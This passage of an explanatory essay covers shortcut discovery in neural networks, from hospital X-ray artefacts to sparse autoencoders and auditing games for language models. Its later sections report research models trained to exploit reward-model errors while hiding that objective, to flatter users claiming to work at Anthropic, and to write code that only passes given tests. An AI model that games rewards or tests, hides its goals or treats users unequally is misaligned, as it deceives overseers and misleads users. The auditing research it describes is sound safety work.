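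Looking at the data also helps. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and its X-rays were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

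*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes drug-discovery networks that seemed to have learned how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Control calculations and an analysis of explanations later showed that the networks had largely memorised similar molecules. The paper adds that researchers have often recognised such effects only in retrospect.

### The missing record of failed searches

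In nearly all of these cases, the researchers looked at many images together and then changed the input or the training data to test what they had found. Medical expertise and poor results on outside data played a large part in the hospital cases. The ImageNet searches needed neither, since anyone can tell a bird feeder from a hummingbird. These practices may not explain the successes, because teams that found nothing may have worked in the same way.

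Teams that look for shortcuts and find none rarely publish. Ten reported discoveries could come from 12 searches or from 1,000, so the published cases show that explanations can uncover unplanted shortcuts, but not how often they do. The closest thing to a published null result is in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, which tested collections of COVID-19 X-rays for particular shortcuts. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in one collection and no such differences in three others. But the researchers chose which shortcuts to test for beforehand, so those three collections may contain others.

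The ImageNet studies do report how many features people inspected, but not how many shortcuts they missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two catches. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ shortcuts and have $m$ in common, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For example, if two searches found 160 and 200 shortcuts, with 80 in common, the estimated total would be 400. This estimate would probably be too low for these two methods. Both inspect the last layer of a robust ResNet-50 and rely on heatmaps, so they are likely to miss the same kinds of signal.

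## Does the difference between known and unknown hold for language models?

In one respect, shortcuts are harder to find in large language models. These models write open-ended answers on any topic, so there is no short list of classes to explain, and almost anything in a prompt might affect the answer. Much recent work on explaining them uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and a dispute about whether SAEs are useful centers on whether the user knows in advance what to look for.

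### A dictionary that the user doesn't write

TCAV takes a concept from the user and returns a score. An SAE takes only a model's activations and returns the concepts. It is a small network that learns to copy the activations of a larger one. Let $x$ be the language model's activations at one position in a text. The SAE's encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of feature values, $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = Wz + b$. In one common version, training minimises

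$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the copying error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. The penalty is used because a single sentence contains only a few of the many concepts in a large collection of texts. Each column of $W$ is a direction in the activations, like TCAV's concept vector, except that nobody chose it.

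The penalty also affects which features appear at all. Let $w$ be a feature's direction, with length 1, and let $r$ be the part of the activations that the other features have not yet explained. Giving the feature the value $a$ makes the loss $\lVert r - aw \rVert^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at

$$a = w \cdot r - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or at zero if this is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, a cue that adds 5 to the activations along $w$ gets a value of 4, and a cue that adds 0.8 gets nothing. A faint cue can therefore be missing from the list even if the rest of the network relies on it heavily. FACE's criticism of CRAFT was similar.

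The features have no names at first, and there can be anywhere from 16,000 to a million of them, so researchers use a language model to name them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. Collect texts in which the feature has high, medium and low values.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of the feature.
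3. Give the language model only the description and have it predict where in a new text the feature will be active.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

### The case for using SAEs on unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had disappointing results mainly in tasks where the user supplies the concept, and good results where the task is to find the concept. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it in advance as the answer to the question, even if it is otherwise familiar. The hospital tag fits this definition because the engineer knows what lettering is but doesn't know that it matters.

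They cite two large studies as the negative evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on a language model's activations and on its SAE features, then tested whether adding the SAE classifiers to a set of five standard methods improved the results. Adding them made the results slightly worse when data was plentiful, and gave no meaningful gain when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

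Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in *AxBench*, using generated texts that did or did not contain each concept. The table shows how well five of the methods separated the two kinds of text, measured by AUC.

| Method | What the user supplies | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | Labelled texts | 0.942 |
| Asking a language model | The concept's name | 0.929 |
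| SAE feature that best fits the labels | Labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Labelled texts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that has the concept's name | The concept's name | 0.695 |

SAEs also did poorly at steering, which means changing the activations so that the model's answers include a concept. They scored 0.165 out of 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought SAEs close to one of the fine-tuning methods in this benchmark, but they used supervision to select and label the features.

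Peng and colleagues don't find these results surprising. An SAE's copy contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on the copy is at a disadvantage. But the competing methods all have to start from a concept, and Peng and colleagues argue that these methods are less suited to listing concepts nobody has thought of.

Their main positive example is a method that Movva, a co-author of the position paper, published with colleagues in 2025. It searches for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) breaks the method into three steps. An SAE turns each text into feature values, a statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes what the texts with each selected feature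 have in common. According to Peng and colleagues, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

To look for shortcuts, one could replace the clicks with a classifier's labels. Peng and colleagues, for example, recommend SAEs for finding illegitimate features in medical models. But the result on headlines concerns patterns in a dataset, and a classifier may ignore a pattern that predicts its labels. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a visual tool that relates SAE features to a classifier's own predictions and errors, which is closer to the engineer's task. She would still need a counterfactual test to establish that the classifier uses the feature.

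### A full stop at the end of the text

Kantamneni and colleagues came across an unplanted spurious signal in one of their 113 datasets, where the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

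This is the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues have in mind. But an ordinary classifier trained on the original activations would have led to the same discovery. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. They grant that SAEs may have an advantage, since a classifier gives one combined direction while an SAE can separate several independent cues. Tools for naming SAE features also already exist.

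However, the names are often wrong. In the last row of Wu and colleagues' table, features get a poor score of 0.695 for detecting the concepts they are named after. When the researchers used labelled texts to choose a feature instead, the score rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable feature under another name. Wrong names are a bigger problem for discovery than for detection, because someone who doesn't know the concept has no labelled texts for it and has to rely on the names.

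For example, one feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, did not activate on the French translation of "living room".

Peng and colleagues reply that anyone can check a proposed concept without the SAE. A language model marks which texts contain the concept, and the analyst tests whether those marks predict the outcome. This is a sound way to reject concepts that don't predict the outcome, but it doesn't identify the right concept when the proposed name is wrong. If a classifier relies on Italian place names but the proposed concept is researchers' names, the analyst would test for researchers' names, find nothing and move on.

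### Unstable dictionaries and long lists

The list of features an SAE finds depends on chance. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and matched up their features. For six existing kinds of SAE, the values of matched features had an average correlation of about 0.57 between runs. In one standard SAE trained on an image model, about 4,000 of 12,288 features had a close counterpart in the other runs.

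Here the model stays the same and only the SAE changes, unlike the seed variation in saliency maps, where the explained networks were different. Since the analyst checks each candidate on data, an unstable dictionary is more likely to make the analyst miss shortcuts than report false ones. The engineer could train several SAEs and combine their lists, but would then have more candidates to check. Choi and colleagues propose a different training method that raised the average correlation to 0.78, but they tested it only on small models.

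A long list also brings back the problem of multiple testing, since dictionaries commonly have 131,072 features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing large-scale hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. Splitting the data also helps, because an analyst who selects 20 features on one half and tests their descriptions on the other has to correct for only 20 tests.

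### Can a language model find the same things by reading?

The argument for SAEs also depends on whether other methods can propose unknown concepts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE method with a language model that reads texts. Both methods had to find how two chatbots differ without a list of possible differences. They used the chatbots' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers checked the resulting hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

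The two methods predicted differences in new answers about equally well, and a panel of language models rated their hypotheses as similarly interesting. Both detected that a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters, and the language model described it as using tables to organise information.

In another pair, one chatbot had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods found this, but only the language model detected that the chatbot's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Length is a property of the whole answer, so a method that looks for features at individual positions may miss it, much as saliency maps miss a blur.

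In a third pair, one chatbot had learned to assume that the user was female, and neither method detected this. The assumption never appeared in the answers the researchers collected. In this comparison, the SAE analyzed the activations of a separate model that read the answers, so it had no access to the chatbots' activations, where the assumption might have been visible.

### Four teams and an undisclosed objective

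Auditing games test more directly whether access to a model's activations helps. One group trains a model to have some defect, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. These are unknown-signal tests, but the defect often differs from a spurious signal. A spurious signal is a feature of the input, so the engineer can change the input and see what happens. When the defect is a hidden objective, it causes many behaviours, which different prompts bring out, so she has no single feature to remove. She could notice every behaviour and still not know what connects them. The model has also learned not to disclose the objective, whereas a shortcut usually arises by accident.

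Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. It had learned of 52 fictional errors in their scoring, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate, and exploited them.

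The teams first investigated freely. They then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access, failed. This result alone is weak evidence that access mattered, because a single failure would fall on the team without the data one time in four by chance. But the successful teams reached the answer by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors, after which they could read the list there or ask the model for it. This supports Anthropic's view that access to the documents was crucial.

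Behavioural tests provided useful clues. Teams that chatted with the model saw many odd habits. When they wrote the start of its answer, the continuation sometimes included references to avoiding the subject of reward models.

The best-performing team used SAEs. One researcher found the documents in only 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training documents for texts similar to this sentence worked just as well and didn't require the model's activations.

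SAEs did better when the search started from the behaviour itself. Searching the documents with a recipe for a chocolate omelette found only more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote such a recipe were for errors in reward models, and switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. The researchers who looked at those features already knew the answer, though. Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

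In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the original study's behavioural techniques did not reveal this model's objective. But among the 20 most active SAE features, the researchers found one that was active whenever the model exploited an error, whether by writing needless decimal places or by recommending films. In ordinary text, the feature appeared mostly with chemistry and other technical subjects, so an investigator might have dismissed it. The researchers did not run a blinded game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped investigators in one.

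### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The benchmark contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and each behaviour was trained into four models in different ways. The investigator could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of audited model and tool.

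With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write varied text openings, had the tested model continue them, and returned all the results. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also generated many inputs, and none of the three examined the model's internals.

SAEs helped little in any of the four groups of models. The one notable exception was a model that expresses scepticism when asked about specific laws to regulate AI. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE features. For a given model, an improvement this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but among 56 models it could well happen at least once. Still, the features plausibly did help, because they mentioned AI governance and the investigator then asked about AI policy.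 Three other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes.

The SAE tool computed features on 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only in a particular context, its features may be inactive on such prompts, just as a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. Tools that generate many inputs are more likely to produce that context.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles a spurious signal because it depends on a feature of the input. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Neither SAEs nor the other tools that use activations helped the investigator find this. The most successful tool had the tested model write the user's side of the conversation. Some of the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies. With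 this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Sometimes the investigator didn't use a good clue from the SAE. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. People who overlook a bright tag on a saliency map have the same difficulty.

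These results come from one moderately capable investigator, and a better one might use the features more effectively. They also come mainly from models that the researchers altered by narrow training. Such training tends to leave easily readable traces in the activations, so accidental defects may be harder to detect.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied language models' natural behaviour. One example looks very much like a shortcut. A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returns numbers up to `max + min - 1`, but in 26 of 30 answers Gemma treated `max` as the upper limit. The parameter names caused this error, which appeared in only one of 30 answers when the researchers renamed them `a` and `b` and left the rest of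 the code unchanged.

They collected many such cases and tested whether SAEs help explain them. A language model read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In one condition, it could also inspect the SAE features at chosen positions. Over 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the features made no difference. Across all the settings tried, the change in AUC ranged from −0.005 to +0.004. Two other tools that read activations were no better.

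Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for why such tools did better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is active although nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an investigator can look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. In natural cases, the cause is something in the prompt. The feature list includes it along with everything else in the prompt, but doesn't show that it caused the behaviour. Spurious signals are like the natural cases, because a feature for lettering would be active on every X-ray with a tag, whether or not the network used the tag to choose the grade.

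Peng and colleagues could object that each proposed edit already names a suspected cause, so the experiment tests SAEs on known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues address this with a smaller test. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a related tool, which describes activations in sentences, to suggest why a model behaved oddly. They gave older language models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that such tools may still be useful for generating hypotheses about a model with a planted quirk. But the test suggests that once somebody has noticed an odd behaviour, a language model can often guess the cause without seeing the activations.

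Karvonen and colleagues found their cases with a program that doesn't use SAEs. It collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts. A language model then picks out unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. A full investigation usually takes between 5 and 15 edits and costs one or two dollars. This is a counterfactual test in which a program supplies the candidate causes, so the user doesn't have to suspect anything in particular.

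But the program needs an answer that looks wrong or strange, so a similar program would skip a tagged X-ray that the knee network had graded correctly. The researchers could run the same edits on ordinary correct answers, but at these prices 10,000 investigations would cost $10,000 to $20,000.
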